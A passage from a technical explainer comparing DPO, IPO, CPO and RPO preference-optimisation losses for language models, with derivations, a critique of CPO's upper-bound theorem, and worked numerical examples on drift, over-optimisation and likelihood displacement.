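L_CPO = − average over pairs of [ log σ(βm) + log π(y_w|x) ]

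The second term is the SFT loss on the preferred responses. Xu and colleagues call it a behaviour-cloning regulariser and took the constraint behind it from *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023). That paper leaves the multiplier as an adjustable coefficient. In step 4 they also assume that π_w gives y_w a probability of 1, which their theorem requires but the simplification doesn't.

### What a uniform reference means

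A uniform policy U is a strange reference for language, because it gives a fluent translation the same probability as a random string of tokens. If there are N possible responses, KL(policy, U) equals log N minus the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its output is. The KL penalty in the RLHF objective then only encourages variety and no longer keeps the policy near a trained model.

In the earlier three-response example, the reference gave response C a probability of 1%, and a reward of 3 with β = 1 raised C's optimal probability to 17%. With a uniform reference, the same reward and β give C a probability of 91%, and the reverse KL from the original reference is 3.89 nats instead of 0.33.

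Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) make the same point in general terms in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*. In their analysis, the logarithm of the reference policy is added to the reward the policy learns, so changing the reference changes which policy is optimal.

The cancellation in step 1 also requires U to be uniform over whole responses. *AlphaDPO* (2024) instead uses a uniform distribution over the vocabulary to relate DPO to SimPO. Under that distribution, each extra token lowers a response's log-probability by about 10 nats for a vocabulary of 32,000. The terms then cancel only if the two responses have the same length, or if the loss divides each log-probability by length, as SimPO does and CPO does not.

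### The gradient

Differentiating the loss gives

gradient of L_CPO = − average of [ (1 + w) × gradient of log π(y_w|x) − w × gradient of log π(y_l|x) ], where w = β × σ(−βm)

CPO training raises log π(y_w|x) with weight 1 + w and lowers log π(y_l|x) with weight w, whereas in DPO the two weights are equal. In CPO, w is always below β, which Xu and colleagues set to 0.1, and it shrinks as the margin m = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) grows. If the policy gives y_l about 148 times the probability of y_w, m is −5 and w is 0.062, so the upward weight is 1.062. When m reaches 30, w is only 0.005.

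As written, CPO is mostly SFT on preferred responses, with a small push against dispreferred ones. The weights do not fully determine the updates, since the gradients they multiply also differ in size. The push seems to matter, because Xu and colleagues got clearly better translations from English with CPO than with SFT on the same preferred data. *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* (2024) uses the same comparison throughout.

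At the start of DPO training, h is zero for every pair, so every pair gets the same weight. In CPO, m starts at the initial model's log-ratio, so pairs that this model ranks wrongly get more weight from the first step.

The likelihood term keeps its weight of 1 however wide the margin becomes. If each prompt has one preferred response y_w, the loss approaches its minimum only as the probability of y_w approaches 1. A policy that always gives y_w has a reverse KL of −log π_start(y_w|x) from the starting model π_start. For a 30-token translation whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.7 under π_start, that is 10.7 nats.

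### The upper-bound theorem

Xu and colleagues justify the uniform reference with a theorem. It states that L_prefer is an upper bound, up to a constant, on the DPO loss with π_w as the reference. They call π_w the ideal policy and argue that lowering the bound also lowers the DPO loss. The proof for one pair has four steps:

1. Assume that π_w(y_w|x) = 1 and that π_w(y_l|x) lies between 0 and 1.
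2. The DPO loss with π_w as the reference is then −log σ( βm + β log π_w(y_l|x) ).
3. Add the constant β log π_w(y_l|x), which does not depend on the policy being trained. The sum is log( q + e^(−βm) ), where q is π_w(y_l|x) raised to the power β.
4. Since q is at most 1, the sum is at most log( 1 + e^(−βm) ), which is −log σ(βm), the preference loss for the pair.

The reference in the theorem is the ideal policy, π_w, so the theorem does not address drift from the starting model. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the usual reference is the SFT checkpoint. Even a perfect approximation to this DPO loss would not hold the policy at π_w. When the policy equals π_w, the margin relative to π_w is zero and the loss is log 2, so training can reduce the loss further by moving the policy past π_w.

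The proof also has a gap in its first step. Probabilities sum to 1, so if π_w gives y_w a probability of 1, it must give y_l a probability of 0. The constant in step 3 is then minus infinity and the DPO loss in step 2 is plus infinity, so their sum is undefined.

Setting q = 0 in the formula from step 3 leaves −βm, which is finite. The theorem then reduces to −βm ≤ log( 1 + e^(−βm) ), which is true for any m. But −βm has no minimum, and its gradient is the DPO gradient without the weighting that Rafailov and colleagues found necessary to prevent degeneration. The bound also becomes looser as training succeeds, with the gap between the two sides growing from 0.69 when βm = 0 to 5.01 when βm = 5.

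One can repair the theorem by letting π_w give y_l a small positive probability. If π_w makes y_w k times as probable as y_l, with k ≥ 1, the same algebra works with the finite constant −β log k. However, the bound then holds for any reference that ranks the pair correctly, even if it isn't ideal. For a reference that ranks the pair wrongly, the bound holds with a constant of zero. Because some version of the bound holds for every reference policy, it is not evidence that L_prefer approximates DPO with any particular one.

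A simpler argument supports dropping the reference model in translation. The reference model affects the DPO loss only through β times the log-ratio of the probabilities it assigns to the two responses. Two translations of one sentence often have similar lengths and wording, so this log-ratio may be small. With β = 0.1, a log-ratio of 2 nats changes the input to σ by only 0.2. For two chat answers of very different lengths, the log-ratio could be 100 nats, which would change the input by 10, too much to ignore.

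Agarwal and colleagues tested the uniform reference without CPO's likelihood term. They trained a 770-million-parameter summariser with DPO's logistic loss, using either the SFT model or a uniform distribution as the reference. Both versions peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, with the average margin (h for the SFT reference, m for the uniform one) ending near 73. With a squared loss like IPO's, neither version collapsed, and the SFT reference gave consistently better results. In this experiment, the shape of the loss affected stability far more than the choice of reference did.

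### From a constraint to a fixed penalty

The constrained and penalised problems, which Xu and colleagues describe as equivalent, are equivalent only if the penalty weight λ matches the limit ε, as with β in RLHF. Fixing λ at 1 leaves ε out of the calculation, so nothing in training checks whether the KL is below ε. To enforce a chosen limit, a developer would have to estimate the KL during training and adjust λ, much as Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β to reach a target KL.

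This KL is also difficult to estimate because it depends on how varied good responses are, and the data contains only one preferred response per prompt. If π_w gave y_w a probability of 1, the KL would be −log π(y_w|x), and a limit of 0.1 would require the policy to produce that exact translation about 90% of the time. A model that gives each of 30 tokens a probability of 0.9 produces the whole translation only 4% of the time, so its KL is 3.2 nats.

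The penalty still has a provable effect at the exact optimum. The best policy's total loss can be no higher than that of π_w, which has no KL penalty, so the best policy's KL(π_w, π) is at most L_prefer(π_w) / λ. If π_w gives each preferred response at least as much probability as the dispreferred one, L_prefer(π_w) is at most log 2. With λ = 1, the forward KL from the preferred data is then at most 0.69 nats. This bound assumes unlimited data and a policy that can represent any distribution. It does not limit how far the policy moves from the starting model, which may be far from π_w.

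Real training can end far from this optimum. Xu, Murray and colleagues (2024), in *X-ALMA*, a later translation paper with the same first author as CPO, report that CPO moves a model's writing style away from the preferred translations. For a group of six languages including Finnish, Japanese and Korean, CPO lowered BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human translations, from 26.5 to 22.2 when translating from English and from 32.1 to 26.5 when translating into English. A neural quality score for translations from English hardly changed, which suggests that the wording shifted more than the meaning.

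The original CPO experiments show a similar fall in BLEU for translation out of English, from 31.9 to 27.0, while SFT on the same preferred translations lowered it only to 30.9. Xu and colleagues attributed the fall under CPO to the weaknesses of BLEU. Many of their preferred translations came from models, so some of the lost overlap with human translations was to be expected. That explanation is weaker for *X-ALMA*, where humans wrote many of the preferred translations.

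*X-ALMA* calls the problem over-rejection. The two translations in a pair often differ by only a few words, so lowering the probability of all of y_l can also discourage wording that it shares with y_w. Before the first difference, the upward and downward pushes on shared words cancel exactly because the contexts are identical, so the harm must come from later words or from weights that affect both translations. *X-ALMA* proposes multiplying the dispreferred term by a factor between 0 and 1 that is close to 0 when the policy gives the two translations similar average log-probabilities per token. This raised BLEU to 27.8 and 32.2, slightly above the values before preference training, which supports the explanation.

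CPO is therefore best seen as a practical heuristic. Its likelihood term directly opposes any drop in the probability of preferred responses and adds little computation. That term probably contributes more to CPO's success than removing the reference model does, since Xu and colleagues found that adding it to ordinary DPO gave translations nearly as good as CPO's.

The way ALMA was trained with CPO probably also kept the policy near its starting point. Training lasted one epoch on about 22,000 pairs and updated only small added weight matrices, equal to 0.1% of the model's parameters. Agarwal and colleagues treat early stopping as a constraint on how far a model's parameters can move. Some of the preferred translations were ALMA's own, so the likelihood term partly reinforced what the starting model already did. None of these limits is part of the CPO loss, and a longer run on other data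 might not have them.

### A likelihood term as pessimism

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a stronger theoretical reason for adding a likelihood term. It addresses over-optimisation, where a policy moves towards responses that the learned reward overrates because the data cover them poorly. A standard remedy in reinforcement learning is pessimism, which means assuming that poorly covered responses are bad until there is evidence otherwise.

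They express pessimism as a game between the policy and an adversary that chooses the reward function r. The adversary tries to minimise

η × [ policy's average reward − baseline's average reward − β × KL(policy, reference) ] + L_fit(r)

L_fit(r) measures how poorly r fits the preference labels under the Bradley–Terry model. The baseline is another policy, whose responses the dataset must cover. The positive number η sets how strongly the adversary acts against the policy. If the dataset contains little information about a response, the adversary can give it a low reward without fitting the labels much worse, so the policy gains little by making that response more likely.

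Solving the game directly would be difficult, but three steps reduce it to a simple loss:

1. Let the adversary choose first and the policy respond. Under certain conditions on the set of possible rewards, this change of order does not affect the solution.
2. For a given reward, the policy's best response is the RLHF optimum π_opt, so one can write the reward in terms of the policy, as in the DPO derivation.
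3. Substitute this reward into the game. The log Z(x) terms cancel and L_fit becomes the DPO loss. The only other part that depends on the policy is the average of −log π(y|x) over the baseline's responses, multiplied by ηβ.

Liu and colleagues call the result Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). With the preferred responses as the baseline, which they used in their experiments, the loss is

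L_RPO = L_DPO − ηβ × average of log π(y_w|x)

With N preference pairs, the trained policy's true average reward provably falls short of any chosen target policy's by at most a constant divided by √N. The dataset has to cover the target's responses well, but not everything the model could write. The constant grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards, so the guarantee is more useful for showing how the error shrinks with more data than for predicting a real model's error.

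Their simplest example has three responses and a single comparison, in which a beats b. The reference model gives a and b 45% probability each and c 10%. The DPO loss is smallest whenever b has zero probability, so a policy that minimises it may put half its probability on c, the worst response. The likelihood term prevents this because only a policy that always gives a minimises the RPO loss. However, this policy gives b zero probability after just one label, so the term protects against unseen responses but not against overconfidence in the labels.

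In tests on two chat models of about 7 billion parameters, RPO kept the log-probability of preferred responses notably higher than DPO did. GPT-4 picked RPO's answers over DPO's in 56% and 54% of 150 comparisons for the two models. With samples of that size, either result could easily be due to chance.

### Why the proof does not cover CPO

RPO and CPO both add the log-likelihood of preferred responses to a logistic preference loss, but RPO keeps the reference policy inside the preference loss. RPO also gives the likelihood term far less weight. With η = 0.005, the value Liu and colleagues chose, the likelihood term pushes y_w up about 1% as strongly as the preference term does at the start of training. In CPO with β = 0.1, it pushes 20 times as strongly as the preference term when m = 0.

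With a uniform reference, the RPO derivation would give a loss of the same form as CPO's, and a likelihood weight of 1 with β = 0.1 would correspond to η = 10. In the theorem, however, both η and β shrink in proportion to 1/√N as the data grow.

A uniform reference would also make the guarantee useless, because the bound includes the KL from the target policy to the reference, divided by √N. For responses of up to 512 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, that KL would be about 5,300 nats. With 20,000 pairs, this term would put the bound on the reward shortfall at about 37, even if rewards could only range from 0 to 1. With an SFT reference 10 nats from the target, the term would be 0.07. The proof therefore has no practical value without the reference model, and CPO does not inherit the guarantee.

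The guarantee for RPO is disputed. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, point out that it relies on a convexity condition: roughly, blending two models the training could produce must give another model it could produce. Language models do not satisfy this condition. Huang and colleagues prove that without it, DPO with an SFT term can fail to achieve the guarantee, and they conclude that the term is insufficient against over-optimisation. They do not show that failure is common, so such a term may still help in practice. They propose replacing the KL penalty with a stricter one. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) instead trains several policies and favours responses to which all of them give a reasonable probability.

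### Two different anchors

*RainbowPO* (2024) classifies preference losses by components such as the reference policy and the SFT loss. The table compares four losses in a similar way.

| | DPO | IPO | RPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity in the preference loss | h | h | h | m |
| Reference policy | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Shape of the preference loss | logistic | squared, with target 1/(2τ) | logistic | logistic |
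| Weight of the likelihood term | 0 | 0 | ηβ | 1 |

IPO anchors a difference of log-ratios to the reference, while CPO anchors the absolute likelihood of preferred responses to the data. For small margins, Tang and colleagues' approximation splits a preference loss into a part that widens the margin and a part that penalises its square. With a reference policy, the second part pulls the odds between the two responses back towards the reference's odds. With a uniform reference, it pulls the two responses towards equal probability, whatever probabilities the starting model gave them.

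Suppose the reference model gives both responses a log-probability of −20, and τ = 0.1, so the IPO target is 5. One policy gives y_w −17.5 and y_l −22.5, and another gives them −40 and −45. Both have h = 5 and an IPO loss of zero, although the second makes the preferred response far less probable than the reference model does. With β = 0.1, the CPO loss is much lower for the first policy (18.0) than for the second (40.5).

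If the first policy had started from a model that gave the two responses log-probabilities of −60 and −65, its margin h would be 0 and its IPO loss 25, because training would not have changed the odds between the responses. Its CPO loss would still be 18.0, since that loss does not depend on the starting model.

A likelihood term can measure drift if it uses the initial model's own responses, which Liu and colleagues mention as a possible baseline for RPO. The term would then equal the forward KL from the initial model to the policy, plus a constant. CPO uses the preferred responses instead, so how much its likelihood term restrains drift depends on how closely those responses resemble what the initial model would have written.

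## DPO, IPO and CPO solved on the same two-response example

When a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, one can find the exact minimum of each loss by hand. Suppose many raters compare A with B, a share p = 0.8 of them prefer A, the reference model gives A and B equal probability, and β = τ = 0.1. The best policy then gives A a probability above 0.99999 under DPO, about 0.953 under IPO and about 0.826 under CPO. A different reference model changes the DPO and IPO results, but CPO's stays at 0.826.

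Let z be the policy's log-odds of A, log(π(A) / π(B)), and let z₀ be the reference's. The policy's probability of A is then σ(z). The margin of A over B is h = z − z₀, and the quantity m in the CPO loss is z. When a rater prefers B, h and m change sign. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default, and Xu and colleagues kept that value for CPO. Setting τ to 0.1 gives IPO a target margin of 5.

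### Deriving the three optima

Each optimum comes from averaging the loss over the raters' labels and finding where its slope with respect to z is zero.

The average DPO loss is −p log σ(βh) − (1 − p) log σ(−βh). Its slope is β( σ(βh) − p ), which is zero when σ(βh) = p. Writing logit(p) for log( p / (1 − p) ), the optimum is

z = z₀ + logit(p) / β

With p = 0.8, DPO adds 13.86 to the reference's log-odds, the millionfold increase in odds mentioned earlier.

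For IPO, the best margin for a label share of p is (2p − 1)/(2τ), as given earlier, so the optimum is

z = z₀ + (2p − 1) / (2τ)

With p = 0.8, IPO adds 3 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 20. The closed-form optimum in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* gives the same result, because the average win rates of two responses always differ by p − ½, however often each appears in the data.

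The CPO loss has a preference term and a likelihood term, and both depend only on z. Its average is −p[ log σ(βz) + log σ(z) ] − (1 − p)[ log σ(−βz) + log σ(−z) ], so the optimum satisfies

β( σ(βz) − p ) + σ(z) − p = 0

There is no simple formula for the solution to this equation, but the left side always rises with z, so a numerical search finds the solution quickly. For p = 0.8, the solution is z = 1.558. The reference's log-odds z₀ do not appear in the equation.

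| Reference probability of A | Share p preferring A | DPO | IPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.999999 | 0.953 | 0.826 |
| 0.5 | 1 | tends to 1 | 0.993 | tends to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.99999 | 0.691 | 0.826 |
| 0.1 | 1 | tends to 1 | 0.943 | tends to 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9999999 | 0.994 | 0.826 |

### Distance from the reference and distance from the labels

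In IPO and DPO, the labels determine how far the policy moves from the reference, so if raters are evenly split, the policy stays at the reference. CPO instead moves the policy to a point that depends on the labels and β, regardless of the reference. With evenly split raters and a reference that gives A a probability of 0.1, CPO raises A to 0.5, a reverse KL of 0.51 nats from the reference. If the reference gives A a probability of 0.9 and 80% of raters prefer A, CPO lowers A to 0.826.

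CPO can therefore drift less or more than IPO, depending on the starting model. With p = 0.8 and a uniform reference, the reverse KL from the reference is 0.23 nats for CPO, 0.50 for IPO and 0.69 for DPO. When the reference gives A a probability of 0.1, the values are 1.46 for CPO, 1.00 for IPO and 2.30 for DPO. In the second case, the starting model gives a low probability to the response raters usually prefer, and CPO has no term that penalizes moving away from that model.

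IPO's limit on drift is a drawback when the reference is wrong. If 60% of raters prefer A and the reference gives it a probability of 0.1, IPO raises that probability only to 0.232, so the policy still usually gives the response that most raters rejected. CPO gives A a probability of 0.609, and DPO gives it 0.865. Whether IPO stays too close to the reference here depends on how much one trusts the reference compared with a 60% majority, and one chooses τ to reflect that judgement.

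### What each setting controls

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes testing whether varying the trade-off parameter in preference training moves the optimal policy between the reference and the human preferences. The next table applies the drift part of this test, using p = 0.8 and a reference that gives A a probability of 0.1.

| β or τ | DPO | IPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99999 | 0.691 | 0.826 |
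| 1 | 0.308 | 0.130 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.539 |

As regularisation grows, DPO and IPO return to 0.1, the reference model's value. CPO approaches 0.5 because its derivation assumes a uniform reference policy. Raising β in CPO therefore moves the policy toward an even split between the two responses, which may take it further from the starting model or closer to it.

When the labels unanimously favor A (p = 1), only IPO's τ still limits how far the model moves from the reference. With a uniform reference, IPO gives A a probability of 0.993 at τ = 0.1, 0.622 at τ = 1 and 0.512 at τ = 10. Under DPO and CPO, the probability of A tends to 1 at every β.

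The comparison at β = τ = 0.1 might seem unfair to DPO, since equal numbers do not mean equal strength. Setting β to 0.462 makes DPO add the same 3 to the log-odds as IPO does when p = 0.8. The two methods then differ only in how they respond to other label shares:

| Share p preferring A | Added log-odds, DPO with β = 0.462 | Added log-odds, IPO with τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
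| 0.8 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.9 | 4.75 | 4.00 |
| 0.99 | 9.94 | 4.90 |
| 0.999 | 14.95 | 4.99 |
| 1 | no limit | 5.00 |

DPO with a well-chosen β behaves much like IPO when up to about 90% of labels favor the same response. The two methods behave more differently as agreement approaches 100%, so IPO's advantage in controlling drift depends on how common near-unanimous labels are.

Observed preferences of exactly 1 are common in datasets with one label per pair. *Explicit Preference Optimization* notes that in some public datasets the observed preference is exactly 1 for every prompt. The same is true of CPO's main translation data, which have one winner and one loser per source sentence.

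### What the likelihood term does

CPO's two terms have different minima. The preference term alone is smallest when σ(βz) = p. For p = 0.8, this means z = 13.86 and a probability of 0.999999, the same as DPO with a uniform reference. The likelihood term alone is smallest when σ(z) = p, where the policy gives A exactly as often as raters prefer it. The sum of the two terms is smallest at a probability of 0.826, close to the label share, because a small β weakens the preference term. At a probability of 0.8, where the likelihood term is balanced, the preference term has a slope of only 0.027.

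The likelihood term also explains most of why CPO's result depends so little on the starting model. Suppose we keep the reference in the preference term, as in DPO, and add the likelihood term with a weight of 1. For p = 0.8, the optimum is 0.821 when the reference gives A a probability of 0.1, and 0.832 when it gives A 0.9. Restoring the reference model barely changes the result here, which is consistent with the translation results for DPO with a likelihood term. It could matter more for long responses with large log-ratios.

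With unanimous labels, both terms push z upwards without limit. The likelihood term pushes harder until A reaches a probability of about 0.96. After that its push fades quickly, and most of the further increase in z comes from the preference term, which fades more slowly. The likelihood term therefore speeds up CPO's approach to certainty when raters agree, although it keeps CPO moderate when they disagree.

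### Why real training gives different numbers

These results are exact optima, and a training run usually stops before reaching one. In an idealised run, z changes continuously at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss. Suppose the labels are unanimous, the reference is uniform, and training time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. After 10,000 units of time, DPO has added about 46 to the log-odds with β = 0.1, 9.2 with β = 1 and 1.4 with β = 10. With β = 10, the probability of A is still only 0.80, although the exact optimum is 1.

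A large β can therefore keep DPO near the reference for the length of a real run. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) also notes that β can slow the approach to a degenerate solution but cannot change the solution. The effect of β also depends on when training stops. At first, a larger β makes the log-odds move faster, because the initial slope is β/2. Later, it makes them move more slowly, because the gradient has shrunk further. With β = 0.1, CPO also reaches about 46 after 10,000 units, so its likelihood term does not limit drift over a long run in this example. IPO with τ = 0.1 gets within 0.7 of its target of 5 after one unit and then stays near it.

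The calculation also assumes that training can set z for this prompt without affecting any other. A language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, which can moderate its updates and may explain some of the restraint seen in real DPO training. Suppose five similar prompts have one label each, four favouring a detailed answer and one favouring a short answer. If the model can adjust each prompt separately, each prompt's labels are unanimous and DPO has no finite optimum. If it must give all five the same log-odds, the combined label share is 0.8 and the p = 0.8 rows of the first table apply.

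Sharing can also lead to the wrong answer. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows this with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second, the best one, less likely. The reference is uniform, and nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses.

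DPO fits those comparisons by raising θ, since the first response beats the third. With β = 10, θ approaches 0.1 in the limit where these comparisons outnumber all others. The probability of the best response then falls from 0.333 to 0.301, and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.97. Neither noise nor a small sample causes this failure, because the labels in this example follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and are unlimited in number. Gopalan and colleagues prove the result for DPO, but IPO and CPO would have the same problem with this policy, because no value of θ can raise both the first and second responses above the third.

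## What the three losses leave free: unseen responses and falling likelihoods

The DPO and IPO losses depend on the margins of the pairs in the dataset, not on KL(policy, reference). A policy can reach the intended margin on every pair and still be far from the reference, because the loss doesn't constrain the rest of its distribution. CPO's likelihood term adds some constraint, but it can also lower the probability of responses that the reference favoured.

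### Why the margin does not determine the KL

The earlier comparison of IPO with CPO included two policies with the same margin but very different probabilities for the preferred response. This can happen because multiplying the policy's probabilities of y_w and y_l by the same number leaves h unchanged, as Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) show in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*. If that number is below 1, the probability that y_w and y_l lose goes to other responses.

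Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the dataset compares only A and B, and A wins. With τ = 1, the IPO target is 0.5. Both policies below meet it exactly.

| | Reference | Policy that keeps C fixed | Policy that moves to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.40 | 0.498 | 0.0062 |
| Probability of B | 0.40 | 0.302 | 0.0038 |
| Probability of C | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.9900 |
| Margin of A over B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
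| Reverse KL (nats) | 0 | 0.02 | 1.54 |

The gap grows as C becomes less likely under the reference. If the reference gives C a probability of one in a million and splits the rest evenly, a policy that gives C 99% has a reverse KL of 13.6 nats, but its margin can still be 0.5.

In a real language model, the compared responses have very little probability to begin with. Two responses with log-probabilities of −20 each have a combined probability of about four billionths. Nearly all of the KL therefore comes from responses outside the pair, which the loss affects only through the parameters that all responses share.

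### The same penalty on different responses

When margins are small, DPO and IPO both include a penalty proportional to the average of ½h² over the dataset's pairs. SLiC's hinge loss has a corner, so the approximation behind this does not apply to it directly. Tang and colleagues compare the gradients of the squared penalty and KL. As in the IPO derivation, let s(y) = log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ), so that h = s(y) − s(y′).

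1. The gradient of KL(policy, reference) is the average of s(y) × gradient of log π(y) over the policy's own responses. Differentiating the logarithm inside the KL gives another term, but it averages to zero because probabilities always sum to 1.
2. Now draw y and y′ independently from the policy and differentiate ½h², holding the draws fixed. This gives ( s(y) − s(y′) ) × ( gradient of log π(y) − gradient of log π(y′) ).
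3. Average over the draws. The products that mix y with y′ vanish, leaving twice the gradient of the KL.

Tang and colleagues omit the factor of two from the result, which does not affect their argument. The KL penalty and the squared penalty push the policy in the same direction if the pairs come from the policy itself. In offline training, however, the pairs come from μ, the distribution behind the dataset. If the policy starts to favour a response that μ never produces, the KL penalty discourages this but the offline penalty does not. CPO has the same limitation because both of its terms are averages over the dataset.

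Tang and colleagues also built an example in which lowering the offline penalty does not always lower the KL. Each response is a point on a line. The reference is a mixture of three bell curves centred on −0.8, 0 and 0.8, and the data come from three narrower bell curves with randomly placed centres. The policy is the reference shifted sideways by a distance c, the only number training can adjust. The KL and the offline penalty are both zero at c = 0, but the offline penalty also has local minima far from that point, where gradient descent can get stuck.

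With a shift of 0.8, for example, two of the policy's peaks lie on reference peaks, at 0 and 0.8, while the third lies at 1.6, where the reference has almost no probability. If the data cluster around 0 and 0.8, the average of ½h² is only about 0.08. The KL is still 9.6 nats, because 30% of the policy's responses are near 1.6.

The example is artificial, and it has little bearing on the start of training, when the policy equals the reference and both penalties are at their minimum. Tang and colleagues found that in language models, too, the two penalties were well correlated near the reference and less so further away. The offline penalty is therefore a reasonable substitute for KL while drift is small, but becomes unreliable when drift is large and control matters most.

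The formal link between DPO and RLHF does not remove this difficulty, because it applies to exact minima over all possible policies. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that the link can fail once anything restricts the policy, such as early stopping or a limited network. They compare the gap to the difference between forward and reverse KL. In a test with three responses, they added the same extra penalty to DPO and to RLHF with the correct reward. The two methods gave matching results when the penalty was zero, and their results diverged as it grew.

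### Many policies with the same loss

IPO's uniqueness theorem fails when the dataset lacks some of the responses the reference can produce. Azar and colleagues give an example in an appendix, where the reference is uniform over y₁, y₂ and y₃ but the dataset contains only y₁ and y₂, in equal numbers. The IPO loss then depends only on the ratio π(y₁)/π(y₂), so any policy with the right ratio is a global minimum, whatever probability it gives y₃.

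IPO's drift limit of 1/τ nats applies to π_opt, the solution of the original win-rate objective, but π_opt is now only one of the loss's infinitely many minima. Suppose y₁ always beats y₂ and τ = 1. Then π_opt gives y₃ a probability of 0.23 if it would lose to both of the others and 0.44 if it would beat both. The objective keeps y₃ fairly close to its reference probability of 0.33 even though nobody has rated it, while the loss allows any value from 0 up to, but not including, 1.

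Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, extend the point to DPO and SLiC by adapting a result from *Contrastive Preference Learning*. (The first author also led the original DPO paper.) They write the dataset as a matrix with one row for each comparison and one column for each possible response. A row has +1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this matrix by the list of all the policy's log-ratios gives the margins, so a change that the matrix sends to zero leaves the loss unchanged. The proof then has three steps:

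1. Start from a policy that minimises the loss.
2. Lower the log-probabilities of compared responses in a way that changes no margin, for example by the same amount for all of them.
3. Give the missing probability to a response that appears in no comparison. Its column contains only zeros, so this does not change the loss either.

Their example has three responses and two comparisons, in which y₁ beats y₂ once and loses to it once. If the reference gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, any policy that also gives them equal probability minimizes the DPO loss. The policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) therefore fit equally well. Strictly, the second is a limit, since the logarithm of zero is undefined, but a policy can come arbitrarily close to it.

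The theorem requires that some change to the compared responses' likelihoods leave every margin unchanged. Every dataset of pairs meets this condition, because lowering the log-likelihoods of all of a prompt's compared responses by the same amount never changes a margin. Rafailov and colleagues call this the harder of their two conditions to meet and suggest contradictory preferences as one way to meet it, but such preferences matter only because they give DPO a finite minimum.

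### CPO and the responses outside the data

CPO's likelihood term rules out the policy (0, 0, 1), since giving a preferred response zero probability makes the loss infinite. On the same two comparisons, CPO has a single minimum at (0.5, 0.5, 0). Whether this limits drift depends on the reference. Suppose the reference gives y₃ a probability of 0.90 and the other two 0.05 each. With β = τ = 0.1, the average losses per comparison are:

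| Policy (y₁, y₂, y₃) | Reverse KL (nats) | DPO loss | IPO loss | CPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) | 0 | 0.69 | 25 | 3.69 |
| (0.001, 0.001, 0.998) | 0.10 | 0.69 | 25 | 7.60 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 2.30 | 0.69 | 25 | 1.39 |

DPO and IPO give all three policies the same loss, but training that starts from the reference stays there because the gradients of the two contradictory comparisons cancel. CPO gives the lowest loss to the policy that has moved furthest. That policy gives zero probability to the response that the reference gave nine times out of ten, so the forward KL from the reference is infinite.

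The same thing happens at the exact optimum for any prompt in the dataset. If a policy gives some probability to unseen responses, we can remove it and scale up the probabilities of all the compared responses by a common factor. This leaves the difference m between the two log-probabilities unchanged but raises the log-probability of every preferred response, so the CPO loss falls. An optimal CPO policy therefore gives unseen responses no probability. The same is true of SFT, but in practice SFT models do not reproduce only their training data, because networks generalise and training stops early. CPO's behaviour away from the data also depends on generalisation and early stopping, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF would directly protect an unseen response's probability.

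Coverage therefore matters for all three methods. If the pairs omit a kind of response, DPO and IPO do not constrain its likelihood, and CPO trains the model to avoid it.

### A toy test with 27 sequences

Because training starts from the reference, one might expect it to find a minimum nearby. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with a small tree that imitates text generation. The policy makes three choices in a row, each from three options, so there are 27 possible sequences. They first trained a recurrent neural network on three demonstrated sequences. They then trained it on a single comparison between two of those sequences, using DPO, IPO or SLiC with β set to 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5.

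All three losses moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the comparison, concentrating it on a few of them. The probability of the compared sequences, including the preferred one, could shrink considerably. The trends were similar for every β, but the results were noisy. In one DPO run the preferred sequence kept much of its probability, and three repetitions gave different outcomes, as expected from a loss with many solutions.

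Rafailov and colleagues deliberately used only one comparison, an extreme shortage of data, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to real models. The test does show that a policy can shift probability to responses it has not seen even when it starts at the reference. They did not test CPO, whose likelihood term would have opposed the fall in the preferred sequence's likelihood.

### Why the preferred response can become less likely

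In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the average log-probability of preferred responses while the preference loss also falls. They call it benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

The loss permits displacement, but displacement also requires different responses to share parameters. If every response had its own adjustable logit, a DPO step would raise the logit of y_w, lower that of y_l and leave the others unchanged, so y_w would always become more likely.

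A language model turns the prompt and the text so far into a hidden vector. A token's logit is the inner product of this hidden vector and the token's output vector. Training on a pair of single-token responses moves the hidden vector in the direction of y_w's output vector minus y_l's. If these output vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may have little to do with y_w.

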